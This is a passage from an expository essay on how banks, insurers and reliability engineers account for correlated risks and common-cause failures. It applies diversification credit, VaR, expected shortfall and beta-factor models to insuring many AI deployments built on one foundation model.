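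The bank calculates the capital for each loan separately and adds up the results. It gets no further credit for diversification, because the formula already assumes that the risks specific to each borrower have averaged out completely. The Joint Forum points out that the formula therefore doesn't adjust for a portfolio that has a few very large loans or is poorly diversified in some other way. It treats a bank that lends only in one region the same as one that lends across a continent.

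AI products built on the same foundation model have a similar structure. M would be the condition of the model, which a hidden fault or a bad update could damage, and e would cover the differences between customers. Selling more policies averages out e but not M. R measures how much the losses depend on the model, and the table shows how strongly the capital depends on R.

The comparison has limits. Regulators can study defaults over several recessions, but foundation models have no record that long. The normal distribution may also describe a model's condition poorly, since a serious fault can appear suddenly instead of developing gradually. And an insurer may cover products built on several models, which would require several factors, possibly correlated.

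### Risks that compound

The total risk can be larger than the sum of the separate risks, so adding them without any diversification credit is not always cautious. *Findings on the interaction of market and credit risk* (2009), a Basel Committee working paper, came out of a project that began before the financial crisis. Hartmann, Kwast and Praet (2009) summarise its results in *Towards the integrated measurement and management of market and credit risk*. They call it the compounding effect when the total exceeds the sum, and their clearest example is a loan in foreign currency.

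Suppose a borrower earns 125 in its home currency and owes a foreign-currency debt now worth 100. The bank has borrowed the same foreign currency to fund the loan. The borrower can still repay if its income falls to 105 and the exchange rate stays the same, or if the home currency falls so that the debt is worth 120 and its income stays at 125. Measured separately, neither event costs the bank anything. If both happen, the borrower has 105 to pay a debt of 120, and the bank loses 15.

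In a study of such loans in Austria, the total risk for a borrower with a weak credit rating of B+ was 1.5 to 7.5 times the sum of the separately measured risks. The gap was larger for borrowers with lower ratings.

Raupach (2015), in *Calculating trading book capital*, found the same effect in ordinary corporate bonds, whereas foreign-currency loans are a fairly special case. A bank can lose money on a bond because the company's rating falls, or because investors demand higher interest from all companies with that rating. A downgrade can also leave the bond more exposed to the second kind of loss. Under realistic conditions, the total VaR was up to 50 per cent larger than the sum of the separate figures for the two risks, and the gap was wider when measured by expected shortfall. The effect did not appear for every bond, and Raupach cites an earlier study of 24 B-rated bonds in which the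 total, measured in standard deviations, was only 67 per cent of the sum.

The square-root formula can't represent compounding, because its largest possible result, at a correlation of 1, is the simple sum. The half-and-half rule counts only half of any excess over that sum. If the separate figures add up to 200 but the model's total is 300, the bank has to hold 250. However, Raupach found that one part of the Basel reform removed the problem for the bonds in the study by moving downgrade risk into the same model as changes in spreads.

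The failures of an AI system and of a second AI system that checks its work could compound in the same way, if neither failure alone causes a loss.

Risks don't always compound, and Hartmann and colleagues also describe research on British data in which adding interest-rate risk and credit risk overstated the total over longer periods. When rates rise, more borrowers default and the bank's own borrowing costs go up quickly, but the bank can later charge its customers more, which offsets some of the losses. The researchers could tell compounding from offsetting only by modelling how each event affected the same loans, because a correlation between two finished totals would not have shown the difference.

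### Why supervisors distrust larger credits

The Joint Forum interviewed financial firms and supervisors in 2009, when the financial crisis had just tested their models. Some firms reported diversification credits of up to 60 per cent. Others didn't calculate a credit for the whole group because they did not believe it would hold in a crisis.

Part of the credit could come from how a firm set up its calculation. A firm that divided its risks into more categories usually found more credit, although the risks themselves were unchanged. Many firms had designed their models to divide capital between departments, which requires only relative figures, and later used them to decide how much capital the whole firm needed. Few users believed that an event with a probability of 0.1 per cent in such a model would happen only once in a thousand years.

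Firms' internal checks were also biased, because managers complained when a model assigned their department too much capital but not necessarily when it assigned too little. The Joint Forum expected that using these models to set legal requirements would make firms even more eager to find diversification. However, it found no evidence that the models had caused any firm to fail in the crisis.

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, which later became the European Banking Authority (EBA), looked at the same problem in 16 cross-border banking groups (CEBS 2010). Its paper concerns Pillar 2 of the Basel framework. Pillar 1 sets the formulas for a bank's minimum capital requirement, and Pillar 2 is the supervisor's review of whether a particular bank needs more. For Pillar 2, banks estimate their own capital needs, and many subtract a credit for diversification between types of risk.

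Ten of the groups supplied detailed figures, and eight of them had claimed diversification credit. The ten groups' estimates totalled about 248 billion euros before the credit and 216 billion after it, a reduction of 13 per cent. CEBS found little to support these numbers. Some banks set their correlations by expert judgement and generally rounded the results, and one bank had a matrix with 90,000 cells to fill. None had a suitable method for checking its past diversification estimates against what had happened, although one had begun to develop a test.

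CEBS accepted that diversification exists, but it advised supervisors to recognise diversification credit between types of risk only after a detailed review, and only if the bank had a sound quantitative basis for it, independent internal checks and proof that the assumptions suited its business. It quoted the Basel working paper's warning that the benefits are "by no means a foregone conclusion". According to Raupach, the EBA's later guidelines, from 2014, rule out any credit between types of risk when supervisors assess how much capital a bank needs under Pillar 2.

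### The banks' case for more credit

Banks object that rules which ignore diversification can discourage them from reducing risk. Suppose a bank owns a company's bonds and sells its shares short, so it profits on the shares if the company gets into trouble. The expected shortfall is 100 for the bonds and 100 for the shares, but only 40 for the two together. Under the half-and-half rule, the bank must hold 120. If it drops the hedge and keeps only the bonds, it takes much more risk but must hold only 100. The incentive to drop the hedge is even stronger under the standardised approach, which adds the classes together.

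In *Banks claim trading book rules will hit hedges*, the Dutch bank ING warned that proposed limits on diversification would raise the measured risk of some hedged positions by 133 per cent. Under the half-and-half rule, a position's measured risk would rise by this much if its separate figures added up to about 3.7 times the diversified figure. *Loss of diversification benefits 'will drive higher FRTB charges'* reports an independent study that also found that the loss of diversification credit was a significant cause of higher requirements. The study suggested that this could be one reason banks were reluctant to use internal models. FRTB stands for the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, the reform that produced both approaches to market risk.

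The banks are right that a fixed limit treats a dependable hedge like a doubtful one. But in the bond example, the 40 comes from the bank's own model, and the hedge works only if the shares fall when the bonds do. The bank also has an interest in reporting 40 rather than 60. A better rule would give more credit to hedges that had worked in past crises, but supervisors would then have to judge each one, and the 2010 reviews found that banks could rarely supply the evidence.

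### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The Basel standards have no legal force in a jurisdiction until it adopts them, and the large jurisdictions have been waiting for one another to act. The Committee's market risk standards have an effective date of January 2023.

The EU's new market-risk requirements were due to apply in full from January 2027. In June, Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) reported that the European Commission would use a temporary regime until the end of 2029, unless member governments or the European Parliament vetoed it within six months. The framework remains, and Alves (2026), in *Bruxelas suspende temporariamente regras de capital de mercado*, describes the temporary regime as a three-year cushion against a sudden rise in capital requirements. According to Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen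 as vital for IMA adoption*, the regime had done little by October to encourage banks to use internal models.

The Commission is also working on permanent changes, and the disputed points include the diversification credit between risk classes. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported on 3 December that dealers want a new correlation parameter for diversification across asset classes. The parameter would replace the simple addition in the standardised approach with something closer to the insurers' matrix.

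Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed in July 2025 to introduce most of the Basel package in January 2027 and the new internal models for market risk a year later. The EU cited uncertainty about British and American plans as a reason for its own delay.

American regulators published new proposals in March 2026. For the largest banks, a single approach based on standardised methods would replace the "advanced approaches", which rely on banks' own models (Orrick, 2026). Those banks would then no longer use the single-factor formula to set their credit-risk requirements. The package also includes a market-risk rule that builds on the Fundamental Review (Debevoise, 2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected to finalise the rules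 shortly but gave no date.

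## Why a correlation coefficient can miss losses that strike together

Suppose an insurer covers 100 deployments of one AI model. In any year, each deployment has a 5 per cent chance of failing for its own reasons, such as badly written instructions, and a failure costs the insurer 1 unit (say, a million euros). There is also a 0.6 per cent chance of a common shock, a single event that strikes many or all of the risks at once. Here the shock is a faulty update that makes all 100 deployments fail. No deployment can cost more than 1 unit in a year, and the shock and the separate failures are all independent of one another.

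### What the formula gives and what the insurer needs

A deployment gets through the year if it doesn't fail by itself and the shock doesn't happen. The probability of that is 0.95 × 0.994 = 0.9443, so it fails with probability 0.0557.

Two deployments both fail if the shock happens, or if it doesn't and they both fail independently. The probability of this is 0.006 + 0.994 × 0.05² = 0.008485. If their failures were independent overall, it would be 0.0557² = 0.003102. The difference, 0.005383, is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of a single loss, 0.0557 × 0.9443 = 0.0526, gives a correlation of 0.102.

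The stand-alone requirement for each deployment is 1, because its chance of failing is far above 0.5 per cent. The stand-alone sum is therefore 100, and the square-root formula gives

√(100 + 9,900 × 0.102) ≈ 33

This is a diversification credit of 67 per cent. But the shock comes in 0.6 per cent of years, and an insurer with less than 100 can't pay for it. Any smaller amount of capital would therefore fail more often than once in 200 years. The true 99.5 per cent VaR is 100, and the right credit is zero. (Measuring losses from their average would reduce all these amounts by the same 5.6 per cent and leave the credits unchanged.)

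The correlation is low because it is calculated from all failures, and any given failure has an 89 per cent chance of having occurred without a shock. The VaR, however, depends on the worst half per cent of years, and the shock causes the heavy losses in all of them.

A different cause could produce the same correlation and a much smaller VaR. Suppose there is no shock, but the failure rate of all 100 deployments varies smoothly from year to year, following a beta distribution. We can set the spread so that each deployment still fails with probability 0.0557 and each pair still has a correlation of 0.102. The square-root formula again gives 33, but the VaR is now about 40. An analyst who knew only the stand-alone requirements and the correlations could not tell which portfolio the insurer had.

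In practice, the analyst might not find the correlation of 0.102. A twenty-year record has an 89 per cent chance of containing no shock, and failures are independent in years without one. The analyst would then estimate a correlation close to zero, for which the formula gives only 10.

### The choice of risk measure

If the chance of the shock falls from 0.6 to 0.4 per cent, or from about one year in 167 to one in 250, the shock no longer fills the worst half per cent of years, and the VaR falls from 100 to 13. Capital of 13 is enough in just over 99.5 per cent of years, but in a shock year the insurer is still short by 87.

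Expected shortfall changes much less. The worst 0.5 per cent of years now consists of the 0.4 per cent with a shock and another 0.1 per cent in which unusually many deployments fail independently. The loss is 100 in the shock years and averages about 13.6 in the others, so the ES is (0.4 × 100 + 0.1 × 13.6) / 0.5, or about 83.

| Chance of the shock | 99.5% VaR | ES, worst 0.5% | ES, worst 2.5% |
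|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 13 | 83 | 25 |
| 0.6% | 100 | 100 | 32 |

No insurer could use its records to tell these two probabilities apart, yet the choice between them changes the VaR almost eightfold. A requirement based on VaR could therefore depend entirely on a guess about whether the shock's probability is above or below 0.5 per cent. The insurer would also have a strong reason to argue for the lower probability. ES is less sensitive to that guess because it reflects both the size and frequency of losses beyond the threshold.

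ES is not enough by itself, because the choice of level matters as much as the choice of measure. The last column averages losses over the worst 2.5 per cent of years, the level in the Basel rules for traded risks. Ordinary bad years pull that average down, so even with a 0.6 per cent chance of a shock the ES is only 32, about a third of what the insurer would need in a shock year.

### Where the square-root formula is exact

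The square-root formula is exact when the risks jointly follow an elliptical distribution, so called because, for two risks, the lines joining equally likely outcomes are ellipses. The normal distribution is elliptical, and so is Student's t, which has a similar shape but produces extreme values more often.

The derivation in the first section used the normal distribution, but it works for all elliptical distributions, because any weighted sum of elliptical risks has a distribution of the same shape as each single risk, with only a different average and spread. Only the multiple of the standard deviation changes from one elliptical distribution to another. It is 2.58 for the normal distribution and 3.26 for a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom mean more frequent extremes. The same argument works for expected shortfall.

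The 100 deployments don't have this property. A single deployment's VaR is 4.1 standard deviations above its average, while the portfolio's is 12.3. The two distributions have quite different shapes because a single deployment can only succeed or fail, while the portfolio's total is usually about 5 and occasionally 100.

The formula can be inexact even when each risk has a suitable distribution on its own. Two independent Student losses, for example, are not jointly elliptical, and the formula is not exact for them. Paulusch and Schlütter (2019), in *Sensitivity-implied tail-correlation matrices*, warn that the formula can be substantially wrong when losses have heavy tails (very large losses are fairly common) or when the risks depend on each other non-linearly.

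In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), a well-known critique of correlation, the mathematicians Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann accept it as a natural measure for elliptical risks but show that several common beliefs about it fail for other risks. One is that the risks' separate distributions and their correlation together determine how they behave jointly. The two portfolios with VaRs of 100 and 40 are a counterexample. Another is that a correlation can always reach 1 if the risks are closely enough linked. Two losses whose logarithms are normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, have a correlation of only 0.67 even if they always rise and fall together, so that either one determines the other exactly. A firm that put 0.67 into the square-root formula would get a diversification credit for risks that never offset each other.

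### Copulas and tail dependence

Statisticians often describe dependence with a copula instead. They replace each loss by its rank in its own distribution, so that a loss larger than 99 per cent of possible outcomes becomes 0.99. The copula is the joint distribution of these ranks. It fully describes how the risks move together, but not how large each one is. Abe Sklar's 1959 theorem states that any joint distribution can be split into the separate distributions of the losses and a copula, and rebuilt from them. If the losses are continuous, the copula is unique.

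A Gaussian copula simulation draws a pair of correlated normal numbers, converts each into its percentile, and looks up the loss at that percentile. The losses can have any distribution, but their percentiles move together as those of the normal numbers do. The Basel formula for loans links borrowers in this way.

For the Student copula, the simulation divides both normal numbers by the same random quantity before taking the ranks. When that quantity is small, both numbers become extreme. The shared divisor acts somewhat like a common shock, although its strength varies continuously.

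Tail dependence is the tendency of risks to produce extreme losses together. Its usual measure is the probability that one loss passes a very high threshold if the other has passed it, in the limit as the threshold rises towards the worst possible outcome. For the Gaussian copula this limit is zero at any correlation below 1. For the Student copula it is positive, even when the correlation is zero. The table gives the probability at several thresholds for a correlation parameter of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom:

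| Threshold for each loss | Independent | Gaussian copula | Student copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% | 28% |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The two copulas differ little in moderately bad years. In the worst 0.5 per cent of years, which are the ones that matter for a Solvency II requirement, the Student copula makes a joint loss almost three times as likely. Most of an insurer's data come from ordinary years, so the insurer has little evidence for choosing between the two.

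In *Risk aggregation, dependence structure and diversification benefit*, Bürgi, Dacorogna and Iles (2008) point out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused claims in both property and life insurance, which are usually uncorrelated, while the fall in share prices reduced the value of insurers' investments. They compared several ways of modelling dependence and found that the diversification credit depended strongly on the method. Relying on rank correlation, which averages over ordinary and extreme years, greatly overstated the credit. They also acknowledged that dependence in extreme events is hard to calibrate because such events are rare by definition.

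### No diversification at almost any correlation

Pfeifer (2013), in *Correlation, Tail Dependence and Diversification*, gives an example in which the VaR of two risks together is larger than the sum of their separate VaRs, whatever the correlation. A loss X can be 0, 50 or 100 and a loss Y can be 0, 40 or 50. In 99.4 per cent of years X is 0 or 50 and Y is 0 or 40. The other 0.6 per cent of years are fixed as follows:

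| X | Y | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 40 | 140 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 150 | 0.4% |

The 99.5 per cent VaRs are 50 for X and 40 for Y, which add up to 90. But the total loss is at most 90 in only 99.4 per cent of years, so its VaR is higher, at 100.

Pfeifer then rearranges the ordinary years. The correlation is −0.95 if one of X and Y is usually zero when the other isn't, and 0.79 if they usually occur together. Every value in between is possible without changing either risk's own distribution, and the combined VaR is always 100. Over that range, the square-root formula gives values from 17 to 85.

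Tail dependence doesn't determine the combined VaR either. Pfeifer takes two lognormal losses, each with a mean of 1 and a logarithm whose standard deviation is 1. Their separate VaRs add up to 15.9. Within the worst 0.6 per cent of years, Pfeifer pairs the largest values of one loss with less extreme values of the other, so that every such year has a large total. The combined VaR is then 19.0, although the tail dependence is zero. When Pfeifer makes the most extreme losses coincide, tail dependence rises to its maximum of 1, but the combined VaR falls slightly, to 18.5, because some of the losses are now concentrated in a few years beyond the threshold, where VaR doesn't measure their size.

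Pfeifer designed these dependence structures to make the point, and they don't show that real risks usually behave this way. For lognormal losses with a logarithmic standard deviation of only 0.1, the combined VaR is less than 2 per cent above the sum of the individual VaRs. But the examples do show that one can't infer a diversification credit from a correlation or tail-dependence coefficient alone. Pfeifer concludes that diversification has no meaning without a well-defined model of how the risks behave together.

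### Subadditivity

A risk measure is subadditive if the figure for two risks together is never larger than the sum of their separate figures. The property guarantees that a diversification credit can't be negative. It is one of four conditions that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed for a sensible risk measure, which they call coherent. The other three are:

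- If one position always loses at least as much as another, its figure is at least as high.
- Adding a certain loss of 10 raises the figure by 10.
- Doubling a position doubles its figure.

Without subadditivity, a firm could reduce its total requirement by splitting into two companies without changing its risks. A supervisor who added up the requirements of several departments also couldn't be sure that the sum was enough for the whole firm.

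VaR satisfies the three conditions in the list but not always subadditivity, as the two loans in the first section showed. It can also fail for an insurer with two books of 100 deployments each, run on unrelated models that each have a 0.4 per cent chance of a shock. Each book has a VaR of 13, so the sum is 26. But the chance that at least one model has a shock is about 0.8 per cent, which is above the threshold, so the VaR of the two books together is 104. By this measure, spreading the business across two independent models makes the insurer four times riskier.

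Expected shortfall (ES) is about 83 for each book and 107 for the two together, which gives the insurer a credit of 35 per cent for using two models. ES is subadditive as long as the average loss is finite, meaning that the ES of a total can't be larger than the sum of the ES of its parts. This is because the ES of a total is its average over its worst years, and in those years neither part can lose more on average than it does over its own worst years. Pfeifer notes that Switzerland's solvency test for insurers uses ES.

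*Subadditivity re–examined* uses theory and simulation to show that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure. For elliptical risks, VaR is always subadditive at the levels regulators use. The finding is reassuring for losses with smooth distributions, but less so for rare, all-or-nothing shocks with a probability near the regulator's threshold. VaR can also mislead when it is subadditive. A single book with a 0.4 per cent chance of a shock has a VaR of 13 against a stand-alone sum of 100, which leaves the shock unfunded.

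### When pooling very large losses raises the VaR

Even independent risks can fail to diversify if their tails are heavy enough. Many large losses roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^(−α). A lower tail index, α, means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite, and the average of recorded losses doesn't stabilize as data accumulate, because eventually a new loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined.

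Stable distributions show what this does to a pool. Adding independent copies of a stable loss produces a distribution of the same shape, only wider. For N copies, suitably centred, the total is N^(1/α) times as wide as a single loss, and the VaR grows in the same proportion. The stand-alone sum grows in proportion to N, so the requirement as a share of that sum is

N^(1/α − 1)

The normal distribution is the stable distribution with α equal to 2, for which this becomes the familiar 1/√N. For ten independent risks the shares are:

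| Tail index α | VaR of the pool as a share of the stand-alone sum |
|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 32% |
| 1.5 | 46% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 268% |
| 0.5 | 1,000% |

At an index of 1, pooling has no effect. Below 1, it makes things worse, because each added risk brings another chance of a loss too large for the other risks' good results to offset.

*Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness* (Ibragimov, 2009) shows that diversification is preferable when risks are moderately heavy-tailed but not when they are extremely heavy-tailed. *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) gives one version of the theorem, in which value at risk rises with diversification at every loss probability below one half. The risks must be independent, have no upper limit and share the same symmetric distribution, which must be either stable with an index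 below 1 or a sum of such stable parts.

Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves the result for Pareto losses, a standard model of large insurance claims, when their mean is infinite. A weighted average of several such losses, with equal or unequal weights, is more likely to exceed any given threshold than one loss alone. The result also covers some kinds of negative dependence. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes extensions to losses with different distributions. Switching to expected shortfall doesn't help, because it is also infinite when the mean loss is infinite.

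Actual losses are finite, and insurance policies usually have limits. Ibragimov and Walden prove that pooling can still raise the VaR of capped losses if the cap is high enough. The required cap depends on the tail index and the number of risks. With a fixed cap, pooling is harmful up to a certain number of risks and helps beyond it, so an insurer can avoid the problem with low limits or a very large pool. In the 100-deployment example, no loss can exceed 1, so heavy tails do not contribute to the missing diversification credit.

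It is uncertain how often real losses are this extreme. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published estimates of the tail index. The estimates for cyber losses, perhaps the losses most similar to AI losses, are between 0.6 and 0.7. A study of banks' operational losses found indices from 0.7 to 1.2 in eight lines of business. Six were below 1, but only two were statistically significantly below it. Returns on financial assets, by contrast, typically have a finite average. Each estimate depends on a few of the largest losses on record, so it can easily fall on the wrong side of 1. Chen and Wang advise great caution with the usual methods whenever an infinite average can't be excluded.

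Heavy tails and common shocks can also occur together. Ibragimov and Walden (2011), in *Value at risk under dependence and heavy-tailedness*, study models with several common shocks. If a firm can hold every risk in the model, diversification lowers the value at risk of moderately heavy-tailed losses with a finite average and raises it for extremely heavy-tailed losses. If some of the risks are unavailable, diversification can be best even when the tails are extremely heavy.

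### Can a higher coefficient allow for the tail?

Defenders of correlation matrices can reply that regulators don't have to use the measured correlation. EIOPA's calibration rule, for instance, sets the coefficient to the value that reproduces the combined VaR. A regulator can set a coefficient well above the measured correlation to allow for extreme years and still use the simple square-root formula.

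The necessary coefficient is the equivalent correlation from EIOPA's study of internal models. For N equal risks with stand-alone requirements of 1 and a combined requirement V, it comes to

(V² − N) / (N² − N)

With a 0.6 per cent chance of the shock, V is 100, and any coefficient below 1 leaves the insurer short. The correlation of 0.25 that Solvency II uses for most pairs of modules would give a requirement of 51, and 0.5 would give 71. Basel's high scenario, which multiplies correlations by 1.25, would raise the requirement only from 33 to 37.

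If the chance of the shock is 0.4 per cent, V is 13 and the coefficient falls to 0.007. The measured correlation falls only from 0.102 to 0.071, and the formula would now give 28, more than twice the VaR. Using ES over the worst 0.5 per cent of years, the coefficient would be 0.68. No fixed adjustment to the measured correlation could produce all these values. In Pfeifer's example with the two losses of 50 and 40, the coefficient would have to be 1.475, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

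Calibrating each pair separately doesn't solve the problem. With the 0.4 per cent shock, two given deployments both fail in 0.65 per cent of years, partly because of the shock and partly by coincidence. The pair's VaR is therefore 2, and its coefficient is 1. If the regulator puts 1 in every cell, the formula gives 100 for the whole portfolio, almost eight times its VaR. This happens because coincidences matter for two deployments but have almost no influence on whether all 100 fail.

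In a less extreme example, Paulusch and Schlütter found an error in the other direction. Their model insurer has five lines of business with skewed losses, and three of the lines share a common factor. A matrix calibrated on pairs gives a total 19 per cent below the true VaR. An insurer that used it to choose its most profitable mix of business would have a 1.3 per cent chance of exhausting its capital in a year, instead of 0.5 per cent. When they adjusted the matrix to match the total as well, one coefficient had to be 1.376, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. They propose instead a matrix based on how the total responds to small changes in each risk. It reproduces the total for the insurer's current business, but it becomes less accurate as the business changes, and building it requires a full model of the joint losses.

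The defence is stronger when a shock doesn't reach every deployment. Suppose it still comes in 0.6 per cent of years but strikes each deployment with a probability of one half. The measured correlation is then 0.027, and the formula gives a VaR of 19, while the true VaR is about 48. The formula needs a coefficient of 0.22 to produce the true VaR, so the regulator's usual 0.25, about nine times the measured correlation, would be enough. The regulator would need evidence on how many deployments a shared fault can reach to know that 0.25 was enough and that 1 was unnecessary.

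## How engineers allow for backup systems that fail together

Reliability engineers have long had to decide how much to rely on a backup. Suppose a gas pipe has two shutdown valves, and the plant is in danger only if both fail to close. The second valve adds a lot of safety if its failures are unrelated to the first's, but much less if the same supplier made both, the same technician services them and the same sand wears them down.

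### The beta-factor model

Engineers call each redundant unit a channel. Let Q be the probability that a channel fails when the plant needs it. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of these failures comes from causes that strike every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. The probability that both channels fail is then very nearly

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If Q is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the probability that both channels fail is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000. If the channels were fully independent, it would be 1 in a million.

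Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes, so a third channel would remove less than 1 per cent of it. If all three channels failed independently, the probability of failure would fall to 1 in a billion. However many channels the engineer adds, the system can't become more than 1/β times as reliable as a single channel, which here means ten times. The effective number of risks similarly can't exceed 1/r.

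When failures are rare, β is almost equal to the correlation between the failures of two channels. In the square-root formula, a correlation of 0.1 raises the capital for two risks of 100 only from 141 to 148, but it makes a joint failure a hundred times more likely. The effects differ because an insurer adds up its losses, so it loses money even if only one failure occurs, while a plant with a working backup loses nothing until both channels fail.

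The 100 AI deployments in the previous section also follow the beta-factor model. Each has a 5.57 per cent chance of failing, of which 0.6 percentage points come from the common shock, so β is about 0.11.

### Counting shared failures in nuclear plants

In practice, a cause often disables only some of the channels. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes in the internal-events volume of its risk handbook that other models have mostly replaced the beta-factor model in nuclear plants, though the beta-factor model is still useful where data are scarce. The NRC's own plant models use alpha factors, each of which is the share of failure events in which a given number of components fail together.

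Suppose a plant has three pumps and needs only one. In records of 100 failure events in similar groups of pumps, 95 events disabled one pump, three disabled two and two disabled all three. If each pump has a 0.001 probability of failing, the NRC's formula gives a probability of about 1 in 50,000 that all three fail. The same formulas give a β of 0.05. With that value, the beta-factor model gives a higher probability, 1 in 20,000, because it treats every shared failure as disabling all three pumps.

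*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory use a database of failures at American reactors to estimate how often components fail together. When a motor-driven pump fails to start, a second one fails with it in about 1.1 per cent of events. If the cause is environmental, such as debris or abnormal heat, the share is about 3.5 per cent. These shares, called alpha factors, can differ drastically between types of component, so a figure for pumps is a poor guide to strainers.

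The database recorded 164 common-cause failures from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make the factors increasingly hard to estimate, and they think a new method may be needed.

Analysts must also decide which components belong in the same group. The NRC pools emergency diesel generators from several manufacturers because they may still have the same design, and they probably share an environment and maintenance practices. If two types are different enough to need separate failure data, analysts normally put them in separate groups, and so assume that they fail independently. The NRC admits that this assumption is not conservative.

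Its handbook gives an example of what such a grouping can miss. Some reactors have feedwater pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by steam turbines, so that losing one source of power doesn't stop them all. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the seal packing failed in both kinds of pump. The NRC still advises analysts to treat such links as an uncertainty rather than put them into the models, because there is so little data on them.

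### Assigning β from a checklist

Most industries have no such database. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets engineers work out β from a checklist instead. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. The engineer answers about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, differences in technology, staff training, and temperature and humidity control. Each yes earns points, and a table converts the total into a β of between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the logic unit that decides whether to shut the plant down, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves.

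*Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, in Reliability, Maintainability and Risk, has a similar scoring sheet with specific questions. In one column, a computer backed up by hardwired electronics can earn up to 70 points for diversity, and an electronic channel backed up by a mechanical or pneumatic one can earn 100. Separate circuit boards earn fewer points than separate rooms.

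The points rest largely on expert judgement. To see how the resulting values compare with experience, Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They looked for dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed, and counted those that shared a cause with another failure at about the same time:

| Equipment | Dangerous failures | Failures with a shared cause | β previously assumed | β now suggested |
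|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

All the suggested values exceed the checklist's maximum of 10 per cent. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability calculations may have been too optimistic.

The suggested values are well below the raw shares in the table, and the records for level transmitters show why there is room for judgement. Of 54 failures, 13 had shared causes, which gives a β of 24 per cent. But those 13 came from only three events, one of which disabled nine transmitters. An alternative formula counts each of these events as two failures and gives 13 per cent. The failed components may also have belonged to different safety systems, and so not have been backups for each other. Results varied a lot between installations,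 and some had no shared failures for certain equipment.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The checklist is of little use for software. The IEC (2010) describes the relevant annex as a method for hardware-related failures. Two hardware components wear out at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs, so β is 1 for a design fault.

N-version programming was an attempt to keep backup programs from failing together. Several people or teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The gain in reliability depends on how rarely the versions fail together, and many analyses assumed that they would fail independently.

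In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a version of the same program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests. The sets differed so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

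The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

According to the published counts, when one version in an average pair failed, the other failed with it about 1.8 per cent of the time. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.05 per cent. A second version was therefore a useful backup, but much less useful than the theory predicted.

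The average hides large differences between pairs. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine versions also failed on all of them. The Irvine version would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia one, even though a student on the other side of the country had written it.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more versions. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student forgot that they do when the angle at one of the points is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

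They cautioned that they had tested only one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, and that most of the students had little professional experience. They wrote that N-version programming might still work, but not necessarily as well as a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise, not the rigorous method developed at UCLA. He and his former students also criticised the small scale of the problem and the amount of testing. They pointed to a UCLA project with six versions in six programming languages. Its programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

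In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. A voter compares only outputs, and some versions in their own experiment had failed together because of faults in quite different parts of the code. The UCLA team had not tested statistically whether failures were independent, and its 64-page specification had prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the versions to differ.

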